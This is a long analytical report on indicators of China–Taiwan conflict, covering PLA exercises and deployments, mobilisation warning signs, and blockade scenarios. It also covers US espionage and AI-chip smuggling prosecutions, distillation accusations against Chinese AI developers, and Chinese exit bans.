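Beijing responded to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 by cancelling talks and firing ballistic missiles into the sea around the island. The size of a military exercise is a weak sign of approaching conflict, even though exercises use the ships and aircraft that would fight a war. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has held at least one large exercise or deployment around Taiwan every year since 2022, and no war has followed. Preparations that only a real campaign needs, such as taking over civilian ships for months, would be much better evidence, though they might not appear before a blockade.

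### What Taiwan's defence ministry counts

Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense publishes a daily tally of Chinese aircraft and ships near the island, covering 24 hours from 6 a.m. Most news reports of "record" Chinese pressure rely on these figures:

- Sorties: one sortie is one flight, so an aircraft that flies twice in a day counts twice.
- ADIZ entries: an air defence identification zone (ADIZ) is airspace beyond a country's territory in which it asks aircraft to identify themselves. An aircraft can enter Taiwan's zone without entering its sovereign airspace.
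- Median-line crossings: the median line is an informal centreline of the Taiwan Strait that both sides' pilots once mostly respected.
- Navy ships: the ministry gives a number for each day, so a ship that stays for a week adds seven to the monthly total.
- Official ships: these are government vessels outside the navy, mostly coast guard.
- Joint combat readiness patrols: aircraft and warships operate together, and the ministry announces each patrol in a press release.

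*Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) compiles the tallies for the Taiwan Security Monitor, a project at George Mason University. The press release about the patrol of 4 November 2026 listed 14 aircraft, but the count for the full day was 21. Comparing a press-release figure from one month with a full-day figure from another could therefore show a change that never happened.

The ministry's tallies also cover a small area. The highest daily count of Chinese navy ships that month was 12, while Taiwanese security officials reported more than 100 Chinese vessels in the region. Both figures can be right because the officials counted coast guard ships and covered a much larger area. The tallies also leave out ports, depots and barracks on the mainland, where most preparations for a war would take place.

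Whether military pressure on Taiwan appears to be rising or falling can depend on the measure used. Ho and Morris (2026), writing for the Asia Society, compared 1 January to 19 August 2026 with the same period in 2025. Aircraft sorties fell by 51%, from 3,603 to 1,763, and navy ship detections fell by 5%. But detections of official ships rose from 183 to 457, and days with at least five of them rose from one to 33. Sorties and ship detections combined fell by 30%, but that total gives a helicopter flight the same weight as a destroyer.

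The ministry's "official ship" category does not identify which agency operates a vessel. Ho and Morris used separate records from Taiwan's coast guard to attribute most of the rise to China's coast guard. They also warn that the figures measure what Taiwan detected and reported, not China's intentions.

### The named exercises and their triggers

A named exercise is a drill around Taiwan that Beijing announces under a title. The first large drill of the current period, in August 2022, had no title but belongs in the same series.

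| Exercise | Dates | Apparent trigger | Days from trigger to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untitled | From 4 August 2022 | Pelosi arrives in Taiwan | 2 |
| Joint Sword | 8–10 April 2023 | President Tsai Ing-wen meets the Speaker of the US House, Kevin McCarthy, in California | 3 |
| Joint Sword-2024A | 23–24 May 2024 | Inauguration of President Lai Ching-te | 3 |
| Joint Sword-2024B | 14 October 2024 | Lai's National Day speech | 4 |
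| Strait Thunder-2025A | 1–2 April 2025 | Lai calls China a "foreign hostile force" | 19 |
| Justice Mission 2025 | 29–30 December 2025 | US announces arms sales to Taiwan worth about $11 billion | 12 |

A smaller, unnamed drill in August 2023 followed Lai's stopovers in the United States as vice-president. Each exercise came after what Beijing regarded as a step toward Taiwanese independence or American support for it. Econbrowser's *The PRC's Intimidation Campaign* (2025) quotes a report that China's armed forces presented Justice Mission 2025 as a response to American arms sales and a warning to Lai's government. The short gaps between trigger and exercise show that the PLA keeps plans ready and waits for an occasion, much as Beijing does with export controls. The trigger may explain the date of an exercise better than the decision to hold one.

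The content of the exercises deserves more attention than their number. Justice Mission 2025 simulated a blockade of Taiwan's main ports and the interception of its energy imports, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China Taiwan Special Report, December 31, 2025* (2025). The PLA announced five exercise zones, a Chinese maritime agency warned ships about two more, and Taiwan expected activity in an eighth. China's coast guard also had 14 ships operating around Taiwan and the outlying islands, eight of which entered what Taiwan's defence ministry called the "adjoining zone" (Global Taiwan Institute, 2026). On the second day Taiwan detected 27 rocket impacts to its north and south, in what the Taiwan Security Monitor calls the closest live-fire drills to the island on record.

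The exercise was ordinary in size, however. Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Justice Mission 2025 Further Rehearses Taiwan Invasion Operations* notes that Taiwan detected 130 sorties on 29 December, fewer than on the busiest day of an earlier drill. But the rockets landed closer to Taiwan than before, a more threatening change that a ranking by sorties would have missed.

A large announced exercise is at most weak evidence of a slide toward conflict, because such exercises are also common under managed rivalry. At least one took place in four of the five calendar years from 2022 to 2026. With the same small-sample correction as for export controls, the probability of at least one in a managed year is 5 in 7, or 71%. Even if such an exercise were certain during a slide toward conflict, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.4, enough to raise the estimated probability of a slide from 5% to about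 7%.

China held no named drill around Taiwan in 2026, up to early December. That is hardly reassuring, because Beijing decides whether to name a drill, and in November it sent out a larger fleet than in Justice Mission 2025 without announcing an exercise.

### The deployment of November 2026

The deployment built up over several weeks. On 12 October Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, judged that the latest Chinese drills would take place off China's coast and not near Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *PLA drills not close to Taiwan* (2026). Two days later China's navy announced that the aircraft carrier Liaoning had entered the western Pacific for "routine training". *PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M’Ba and Ho, 2026) traces its route through the South China Sea, past the southern Philippines and north again. By 4 November the ship was north-east of Luzon and had apparently almost circled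 the Philippines.

China had more than 100 navy and coast guard vessels in the region at one point in early November, according to a senior Taiwanese security official cited in Lee and Blanchard's Reuters report, *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in ‘silent intimidation’ of Taiwan, officials say* (2026). The drills included simulated attacks on other countries' forces and on cities, including Taiwan's, and a submarine launched an intercontinental missile from the Yellow Sea into the Chinese mainland. By 13 November, about 70 vessels were operating inside the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. The two vessel counts may cover different areas, so the size of the drop is only approximate.

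There were 294 air sorties in November 2026, according to Connell. That was the highest monthly total of the year but 27% below the 402 of November 2025. The busiest day of the year was 2 November, with 49 aircraft, but the ministry announced no joint patrol that day and did not describe any of the aircraft as crossing the median line. On 27 November, 27 of the 33 aircraft crossed it.

The week of the Shenzhen summit was about as calm as an ordinary week in November without a patrol. An average of four aircraft a day appeared from 14 to 20 November. The four patrol days account for 108 of the month's sorties and the burst of 1–3 November for another 90, which leaves 96 over the other 23 days, also about four a day. The PLA held no patrol during the summit week, and the gap between the patrols before and after it was nine days, compared with eight and six for the month's other gaps.

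A similar lull in September was a little clearer. Connell counted 82 sorties over 15–18 September and 15 over 24–28 September, around Xi's visit to Washington. The later count averages three a day, compared with about five on other ordinary days that month. Connell thinks the PLA applies pressure before high-level diplomacy and stands down during it. Chinese officials did not comment on the September patrols, so timing is the only evidence of intent. Two modest lulls can't establish a policy, but they are evidence against any plan to provoke a crisis during a summit.

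No aircraft appeared on 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections. Beijing had a reason to hold back, since threats could have helped Lai's Democratic Progressive Party, which still doubled its number of mayors and county leaders from five to ten, according to Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*. It was the only day without aircraft that month, and the odds of it falling on the election by chance were one in thirty. But a day without aircraft would have seemed meaningful on many other dates too, and a large patrol had flown the day before. Weather can also keep aircraft away. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update*, summed up the previous month as "Five Patrols, One Typhoon".

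### Three readings of the deployment

Taiwan's government sees the deployment as deliberate "silent intimidation". The security official compared it to a robber who points a gun at a bank teller from inside a coat pocket, frightening the teller without setting off the alarm. A foreign intelligence source told Reuters that Beijing appeared to have deliberately left the deployment unannounced so that it could apply pressure without a diplomatic backlash. A named exercise shortly before Trump's arrival in Shenzhen would have been awkward for Xi. However, both sources were anonymous, and Taiwan's government benefits when other countries notice Chinese threats. Much of the publicity also came from that government, whose National Security Council head, Joseph Wu, posted a map of the ships.

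By contrast, *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't* (Yang, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concludes that the activity was probably several overlapping operations and not one coordinated exercise. The number of ships can peak without anyone ordering a surge if enough operations happen to coincide, and the timing makes this plausible. The carrier had been at sea since mid-October, the coast guard had patrolled east of Taiwan since June, and joint patrols take place several times in most months. The foreign source also told Reuters that China normally holds drills late in the year, when the weather is calmer.

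The best evidence that the activity was a single exercise is the Taiwanese official's statement that ships from three of China's regional commands worked together. Morris and colleagues also describe it as one of the PLA's largest exercises in the Indo-Pacific. But ships from different commands can be in the same waters for separate reasons, and the orders and radio traffic that would show whether these ships were coordinating are not public.

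Beijing says nothing unusual happened. An editorial in the state newspaper Global Times, *PLA's 'silent drills' around Taiwan region?* (2026), describes the carrier's voyage as part of an annual schedule and argues that the PLA has no obligation to announce its exercises. But the editorial also welcomes a shift to an "around-the-clock, regularized presence" as a way to deter supporters of independence. This concedes much of Taipei's case, because a routine operation can still be meant to intimidate.

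The CSIS reading needs the fewest assumptions. It is also compatible with intimidation, since commanders who plan operations separately may still welcome their combined effect. None of the three readings treats the deployment as preparation for an attack within weeks, so the choice between them matters less to someone watching for war.

### Routine activity as noise and as cover

An alarm set at 100 ships would have gone off in November 2026 and on 4 December 2025. On the latter date, China had more than 100 navy and coast guard ships across the East and South China Seas, according to Army Recognition's *China’s naval expansion and 100-ship surge increase military pressure on Taiwan* (2025). An official called that deployment "unprecedented", although Japan's armed forces had seen no "sharp" increase since mid-November, according to the naval intelligence blog Station HYPO. Taiwan had reported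 about 90 ships in December 2024. Raising the threshold to 150 would prevent these false alarms, but the PLA could then send out 140 ships without triggering the alarm.

China is also making a wider range of operations routine. Its two older carriers spent nearly twice as many days beyond the first island chain in 2025 as in 2024, according to CSIS's *Tracking China’s Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*. After a Russian–Chinese air patrol, a missile test and new coast guard activity in mid-2026, analysts quoted in CNA's *‘Extraordinary confluence’* (2026) said the moves were not necessarily coordinated but helped make such operations routine. The coast guard's presence east of Taiwan is the clearest case. Ho and Morris date its start to 1 June 2026, after Japan and the Philippines announced talks on their maritime boundaries. In early July a second group of ships relieved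 the first, and China began to call the patrols "normalized". By the end of September a fourth group had taken over.

This routine activity makes exercises a less reliable warning sign and could help hide an attack, as exercises did in 1973 and 2022. Ships already at sea east of Taiwan don't have to leave port in a conspicuous rush, and officers used to frequent patrols may be slow to question a new one. According to Army Recognition, neighbouring armed forces also have less time to respond when many Chinese ships move almost at once.

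Exercises are weak evidence that China intends to go to war, even though they are fairly expensive. Taiwan's armed forces estimated that China spent about $15 billion on exercises in the western Pacific in 2023. Much of that money bought training the PLA wanted anyway, so Beijing loses little by holding an exercise even if it has no intention of fighting.

A drop in activity is ambiguous too. John Culver, a retired CIA analyst who worked on East Asia for 35 years, expects the PLA to stop most regular training three to six months before an invasion to overhaul its equipment. The halving of air activity in 2026 does not fit that pattern well. Ho and Morris find that the decline had already begun in the last quarter of 2025, and by late November 2026 it had lasted far longer than an overhaul should take. Budget choices, less interest in flying near Taiwan during a year of summits, and the purge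 of the high command could all have contributed. Morris and colleagues report that in October 2026 the Communist Party confirmed the expulsion of 16 senior officers, including a former vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces.

### Preparations that an exercise does not need

Culver (2022), in *How We Would Know When China Is Preparing to Invade Taiwan*, starts from what a long war would require. An invasion would use up huge stocks of missiles, expose China to sanctions, and require the PLA to carry an army across the sea while expecting the United States to intervene. Culver argues that China could not hide its preparations for all this for months. The table lists Culver's main signs, the essay's lead times for them, and ordinary events that could also produce them.

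| Preparation | Lead time before an invasion | Ordinary causes |
|---|---|---|
| Surge in production of missiles and rockets | At least a year | Long-term military build-up |
| Halt to the discharge of soldiers and officers | 6–12 months | Political pressure, as in 2007 |
| Halt to most regular training, with overhauls of nearly all major equipment | 3–6 months | Budget limits or a change in training |
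| National mobilisation, including the takeover of civilian ships, aircraft and trucks | At least 3–4 months | Provincial drills, disaster relief |
| Controls on money leaving China, a freeze on foreign assets there, and sale of Chinese assets abroad | "Near-term", with no figure | Currency crisis or trade war |
| Stockpiling of medicine and key inputs, rationing, and bans on exports of minerals, fuel or food | "Near-term", with no figure | Trade war, shortages |
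| Field hospitals near ports and airfields, public blood drives, fuel pipelines at civilian ports | No figure, probably weeks | Large exercises, disaster relief |

The financial signs and the list of stockpiles and export bans come from Gerard DiPippo, then an economist at CSIS. Some would need careful definition before being used here. The mineral ban of 2024 was part of the dispute over chips, so another such ban alone would be weak evidence about Taiwan. China has also been building up oil and grain reserves for years. A sudden order to bring state banks' dollars home, combined with travel bans on the elite, would be stronger evidence.

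A halt to discharges from China's military is one of the few signs with a known false alarm. China stopped discharges in 2007, when Taiwan was preparing for elections, and no war followed. If that was the only case in the 20 years to 2026, the probability of a halt in a year of managed rivalry is 2 in 22, or 9%, after the usual correction for small samples. Suppose a halt would occur in half of slides toward conflict, since a slide toward something smaller than an invasion might not need one. A halt would then be 5.5 times as likely in a slide as in managed rivalry, and seeing one would raise a 5% estimate of a slide to about 22%. This assumes outsiders noticed every earlier case, which they may not have.

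National mobilisation would be even stronger evidence. China last ordered it in 1979, for its war with Vietnam, according to Culver. Local committees would have to take over ships and trucks in public. But rehearsals can look similar. A leaked transcript of a war mobilisation exercise in Guangdong province in April 2022 described plans involving hundreds of thousands of people, almost 1,000 ships and 20 airports, and Culver thinks such exercises are probably annual. Several provinces acting at once and ships not returning to their normal routes would help distinguish mobilisation from a rehearsal.

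Civilian shipping has become a less reliable warning sign since Culver wrote. In the summer of 2025, the PLA used six vehicle ferries and six deck cargo ships in landing exercises, and satellite images showed the cargo ships unloading vehicles directly onto a beach, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China & Taiwan Update, November 25, 2025* (2025). *Everything Everywhere All At Once* (Wang, Bernardo and colleagues, 2026) examines a large exercise in August 2025 that simulated an invasion with a new combination of scale, realism and resemblance to Taiwan's geography. A few ferries at a military port in August are now very weak evidence of a slide toward conflict, but scores of ferries missing from commercial service for two months would be strong evidence, especially outside the summer training season.

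China now makes some war preparations without waiting for a decision to fight. War on the Rocks' *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (2026) points out that China has spent years adapting ferries to launch amphibious vehicles, strengthening dozens of air bases and enlarging its missile forces. Work already finished need not appear in the last six months before a war, so Culver's lead times are better read as upper limits, particularly for munitions and shipping. Troops, fuel and blood would still have to be loaded shortly before a war, because an army cannot stay loaded for years.

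In 2022, the steps China had not taken helped analysts judge the risk of an attack on Taiwan. During the August drills, according to *The big Taiwan question* (2022), Culver suggested that China had avoided steps such as flying crewed aircraft over the island or mobilising amphibious transport ships. In October, when some American officials were reportedly warning of an attack as early as 2024, Culver replied that preparations for such a war should already have been visible but were not. That December, *Is China Planning to Attack Taiwan?* (Heath, 2022) reached a similar conclusion from the available evidence. No attack came in 2024, so they were right, although predictions of peace in a given year are usually correct.

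### Whether a blockade would show the same signs

Culver's list describes a full invasion, but Culver warns against treating that as Beijing's only military option. China could seize a small Taiwanese-held island near its coast. It could also impose a blockade, in which the navy stops traffic by force, or a quarantine, in which the coast guard claims a legal right to inspect ships and turns some away. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and keeps only a couple of weeks' supply of natural gas, so even a partial interruption could hurt it quickly.

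A critic writing for the Gatestone Institute, a conservative American think tank, argues that Culver wrongly assumes Chinese planners think like American ones. The critic says a first strike does not have to look like the Normandy landings, and Americans might not recognise it for months. This is a fair objection to Culver's list as a general warning of war, but it is much weaker against the claim about invasion, because cyberattacks or sabotage cannot put an army ashore and China would still have to assemble and load its ships.

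A quarantine might need little new preparation. China's coast guard already keeps ships east of Taiwan, and during a special operation on 6–9 June 2026 Chinese government vessels hailed foreign merchant ships there, according to Ho and Morris. Beijing could turn such radio calls into orders to stop and submit papers. Meng Kit Tang, writing in CIMSEC's *Asia-Pacific*, suggests that even boarding might be unnecessary, since insurers could make the voyage too expensive first. Tang points to the Persian Gulf in 2026, where tanker transits fell from 138 to fewer than eight within days of insurers withdrawing war-risk cover. However, shipowners there could judge the danger for themselves, so the withdrawal of cover probably does not explain the whole fall.

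The amount of warning before a blockade would depend on how Beijing expects others to respond. If its leaders thought Washington would escort ships through, or that allies would freeze Chinese assets, they would want to move missiles, fuel and money to safe places first, and many of Culver's signs would appear. If they expected little more than protests, they could begin with the coast guard ships already on station. Financial signs are probably the best to watch in both cases, because Beijing would risk sanctions even if nobody fired. A mild quarantine that Beijing could call off within days might come with no warning beyond a legal notice.

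An observer therefore needs a separate threshold for a quarantine. Boarding alone is too loose a test, because the Chinese coast guard boarded a Taiwanese tour boat near the outlying island of Kinmen in February 2024 and seized a fishing boat that July. A better threshold would be a Chinese vessel boarding or turning back a foreign cargo ship bound for a port on Taiwan's main island, then doing the same to a second ship within a week. That would distinguish managed rivalry from a slide toward conflict very well, but it would give almost no warning because the quarantine would already have begun.

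### What exercises reveal about AI as a motive

The timing of the exercises does not suggest that AI prompts them. All six triggers in the table concern Taiwan's leaders, its political status or American support for the island. No named exercise took place in the weeks after the major American chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023. China did deploy about 90 ships shortly after the December 2024 rule, but the deployment also came shortly after Lai's trip through Hawaii and Guam, which fits Beijing's usual reasons far better.

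The remote-access rule of 16 November 2026 is a slightly better test, because it appeared when Chinese forces were already active. The large deployment had peaked before the rule, and air activity stayed at about four aircraft a day for the rest of that week. A joint patrol flew on 21 November, but there were four patrols that month, so one was likely to fall within a week or so of almost any date. The Global Times editorial, which gives Beijing's own explanation, attributes the PLA's presence to separatism and reunification and never mentions AI or chips.

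Stated reasons can be incomplete, and a government that wanted to damage American AI might prefer to talk about sovereignty. The effects of a blockade would not show whether AI was the motive either, because Taiwan's chip factories use so much electricity that cutting off the island's fuel would reduce the world's supply of AI chips even if Beijing did not intend it.

An exercise should therefore change an observer's estimate of the chance of conflict over AI much less than their estimate of the chance of war over Taiwan. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer saw a cluster of Culver's signs and doubled their estimate of such a war from 4% to 8%. If AI would be a main motive in one such war out of ten, the estimated chance of a conflict over AI by that route would rise from 0.4% to 0.8%.

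The details of a rehearsal or a quarantine could change the one-in-ten figure. So far Beijing has practised closing ports and cutting energy imports, which would put pressure on the whole island. Finished chips mostly leave Taiwan by air, so coast guard inspections at sea would miss most of them. If Beijing let food and fuel through but demanded control over air cargo, or blocked the chemicals and machines that chip factories need, AI would become a much more likely motive. Practice strikes on a mock-up of a chip factory would also suggest an AI motive, although planners may rehearse attacks on any valuable industry without wanting a war over it.

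## Espionage and chip-smuggling prosecutions

American prosecutors often name AI chips or designs in their charges, whereas China's exercises around Taiwan have no visible link to AI. Court cases are therefore good evidence that the two countries compete over AI, but poor evidence that conflict is getting closer, because most concern conduct that is years old and governments choose which cases to bring and announce.

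### From an act of spying to a headline

The number of cases the public hears about depends on how much spying takes place, how much of it investigators detect, how often prosecutors bring charges, and how often officials publicise them:

public cases = acts of spying × share detected × share charged × share announced

Suppose, with invented figures, that spies commit 100 thefts in a year. If investigators detect 20% of them, prosecutors charge half of those and officials announce 80% of the charges, the public hears of 8 cases. If the FBI then gets more staff and detects 30%, prosecutors charge 75% of those and officials still announce 80% of the charges, the public hears of 18 cases, more than twice as many, even though the number of thefts hasn't changed.

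The American government largely controls the last three terms, so a rise in cases may reflect Washington's actions more than Beijing's. Prosecutors also sometimes charge innocent people, which the formula leaves out.

### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages about the hardware and software the company's data centres use to train AI models. His is probably the best-known AI theft case, and more than four years passed between the first copying and his sentencing.

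| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 – April 2023 | Ding copies confidential files to a personal cloud account |
| December 2023 | Ding downloads the files, then resigns less than two weeks later |
| March 2024 | Arrest and indictment on four counts of trade-secret theft |
| February 2025 | New indictment: seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage |
| January 2026 | A jury convicts Ding on all 14 counts |
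| 20 August 2026 | The judge throws out the seven espionage counts |
| 1 September 2026 | Sentence of one year less a day |
| 19 October 2026 | US sanctions on five linked Chinese organisations |

The copying began 22 months before the indictment and 44 months before the verdict. The verdict is a poor measure of Chinese behaviour in 2026, because the thefts started five months before the first broad American chip controls. The number of charges is also a poor measure, since it changed from 4 to 14 to 7 for essentially the same conduct.

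To prove economic espionage rather than ordinary trade-secret theft, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Ding had praised China's national AI policies to investors and applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, but Judge Vince Chhabria found this insufficient to meet that standard, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He thought the evidence showed theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that, besides the prison term, Ding received two years of supervised release and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing the conviction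 and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, so the courts have not yet settled whether the theft was legally espionage.

The sanctions reveal more about current policy because the State Department chose to impose them in October. They cover Ding's company, a start-up incubator that had invested in it, and three organisations linked to the incubator. China's Commerce Ministry expressed "firm opposition" and threatened unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry also said China's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The Shenzhen summit still went ahead a month later.

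Delays of several years between an offense and sentencing are normal. On 30 October 2026 the Justice Department announced prison sentences for two men who had worked for China's intelligence service and tried to recruit American military personnel. EconoTimes' *Two Men Sentenced to 30 Months in U.S. China Intelligence Case* (2026) dates a cash drop in the case to January 2022. Traditional espionage cases can take even longer if a source goes unnoticed for decades.

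### How the China Initiative moved the count

The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to counter economic espionage, trade-secret theft and hacking linked to China. The department never defined what counted as a China Initiative case, so journalists at MIT Technology Review built their own database. Two of them explained their method in The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* (2021). They started with the press releases on the department's web page, merged those about the same case, and checked them against court records. Then they added cases that officials had publicly called part of the initiative but that were missing from the page.

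The result was 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both trade-secret theft and theft for a foreign government. Many of the others accused academics of hiding Chinese affiliations from universities or funding agencies, and one concerned turtle smuggling. These academic cases made up about half of new cases in 2020. After the journalists sent questions, the department removed 17 cases with 39 defendants from its page and added two with five defendants, which it described as routine updating. Someone who measured Chinese espionage by counting cases on the page would have recorded a large drop that week.

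Other counts differ. The South China Morning Post reported that Bloomberg examined 50 indictments on the page and found that 38% charged academics with fraud and 20% alleged economic espionage. None of the academics was charged with spying. The Heritage Foundation counted 16 prosecutions for economic espionage or trade-secret theft and 12 matters involving fraud against universities or grant-making bodies.

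Only about a quarter of the people and institutions charged had been convicted by late 2021. Some cases were unfinished, and many defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. But the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) also describes seven cases that failed. In one, a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee accused of hiding a Chinese post. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told the newspaper that the FBI and the Justice Department were under pressure to produce indictments.

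Critics also objected to whom the department charged and how it publicised the charges. In *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, a study for the Chinese American organisation Committee of 100, Kim (2021) found that the department issued press releases for about 80% of cases against defendants with Asian names but only about half of those against defendants with Western names. A count based on press releases would therefore exaggerate the Asian share of defendants even if prosecutors had charged everyone fairly.

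The Justice Department defended the China Initiative by arguing that the threat came mainly from China. About 80% of economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state, according to the department's *Information About the Department of Justice's China Initiative* (2021). Matthew Olsen, who ended the initiative as head of the department's National Security Division, maintained that genuine security concerns had driven its work. But in *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022), he conceded that grouping cases under one label had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

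Olsen put academic cases under closer supervision and told prosecutors to weigh intent, the importance of any false statement, and the link to national or economic security. He also told them to hold back from prosecuting researchers who had voluntarily corrected their disclosures. These rules would reduce the number of academic cases even if Chinese intelligence activity did not change. Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the first broad chip controls came later the same year, so the fall in cases would have been a badly misleading sign of a thaw.

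### What the CSIS survey counts

CSIS lists 224 publicly reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. The list excludes spying on other countries or on Americans in China, most smuggling of controlled goods, and more than 1,200 intellectual-property lawsuits. It would therefore usually omit a chip-smuggling indictment that would have counted as a China Initiative case. Of the incidents whose actor and intent CSIS could identify, 46% involved hacking and 54% sought commercial technology.

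The survey's dates follow no single rule. The former Boeing engineer Dongfan Chung appears under February 2008, when the Justice Department charged him, although prosecutors traced his work for China to 1979. The former CIA officer Jerry Lee appears under August 2012, more than five years before his arrest. A chart of incidents by year therefore mixes when spying happened with when it was discovered.

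CSIS found that 69% of the incidents were reported after Xi took office. It acknowledges that a rise may reflect greater attention and less official reluctance to name China, as well as more spying. The chart shows a sharp dip after Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 to restrict government theft of commercial secrets, but the dip reversed within a year. The agreement may have worked briefly, or hackers may have become harder to detect.

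Careless repetition of a figure can distort the incident rate more than any coding rule. The headline of The Bradford Era's *House report* (2025) gives 224 incidents "in three years", the same number that CSIS gives for more than two decades. The shorter period would raise the average from about 10 incidents a year to about 75.

### Chip smuggling and Megaspeed

Chip smugglers usually buy the chips and lie about their destination. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people, including Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with diverting servers full of Nvidia chips to China. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that a company in Southeast Asia allegedly placed the orders as a front. Prosecutors also allege that the conspirators used dummy servers to pass inspections after the real ones had left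 for China.

A second indictment followed within two weeks, over servers allegedly routed through Thailand. Nvidia replied that its checks had worked and that it had supplied no chips to the would-be smugglers, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* reports a separate scheme in which 74 servers reached China and 56 did not. The number of smuggling cases thus depends partly on how willing third countries are to help enforce American rules.

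The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company that BIS put on the Entity List in November, shows that an inquiry can continue for a long time out of public view. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began examining the company in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The government confirmed a criminal investigation only in mid-November 2026, after the scandal over Jensen Huang had made the company famous and while a senator was attacking the Commerce Department's handling of it.

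On 8 December prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, to the Super Micro case. They allege that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, helped ship them to China, and used his own companies to hide the true buyers, according to Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*. This appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially tied Megaspeed to smuggling, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. The defendants are Liaw, who awaits trial, and Shao and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who are fugitives. Megaspeed itself is not a defendant. The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Huang, and the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

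Some of the alleged customers had ties to the Chinese military, and one of Shao's companies makes parts for missile and radar systems, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). These links make the case more serious than an ordinary financial crime. But when prosecutors announced the original charges in March, they said the defendants had acted "to drive sales and generate revenues". Any ban on valuable goods attracts smugglers who want money, so their prosecution is mostly evidence that the government is enforcing its controls.

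### Accusations of distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. American companies object when a competitor distills theirs, because the competitor can gain some of the model's abilities without paying for the original research. Anyone with an account can collect answers by asking the model questions, without stealing its weights or recruiting an employee.

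OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of the Chinese company DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation.

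These accusations came in company statements and an official memorandum, without criminal charges. Distillation usually breaks a company's terms of service, but it is much less clear whether it is also a crime. The companies have the best data on their own accounts, but outsiders cannot check that data, and the companies have a commercial interest in keeping Chinese competitors out. Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls.

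The Chinese government called the White House accusation groundless. DeepSeek said in material published with its 2025 paper in *Nature* that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although web pages in its training data contained text that OpenAI's models had written. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can accidentally copy a model's outputs from the web and also organise questioning of the model through false accounts.

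Accusations of distillation are a weak signpost because they are easy to make and their number depends on how hard the companies look. Their effect on American thinking may matter more. If officials conclude that Chinese developers can copy each new model within months, they may decide that chip controls have failed, which would make preventive action more tempting. Cutting off Chinese users would still be managed rivalry, but an official argument that only force could stop the copying would signal a slide toward conflict.

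### Detentions, exit bans and travel limits in China

China publishes far less about its security cases, and it too can change the number of known cases by changing how many it publicizes. The Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, opened a public social media account in August 2023 and within weeks announced two cases of Chinese citizens accused of spying for the CIA. A revised counter-espionage law had taken effect that July, extending the definition of spying to cover documents and data that affect national security. After these changes, more announcements were likely even without new CIA activity.

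In October 2025 the same ministry accused the US National Security Agency of hacking China's national time service, which synchronises the clocks of the country's finance, power and communications networks. Eleven days later Xi and Trump agreed the trade truce.

An exit ban stops a person from leaving China, often without any criminal charge. In July 2025 it became known that Beijing had barred a Wells Fargo banker and a US Commerce Department employee, both Americans, from leaving. China's Foreign Ministry said the banker was involved in a criminal case. Chinese authorities also use exit bans in business disputes and against relatives of suspects, so a single ban has many possible causes. Most bans never become public, partly because the people barred from leaving hope silence will get them home sooner.

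Travel limits on AI researchers are more directly relevant. In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States because officials feared they might reveal secrets or that Washington might detain them as bargaining chips. According to reports the next month, some DeepSeek staff had handed in their passports. In March 2026, according to the Financial Times, China barred the co-founders of Manus from leaving the country while it reviewed Meta's agreed purchase of the AI company. China blocked the deal in April.

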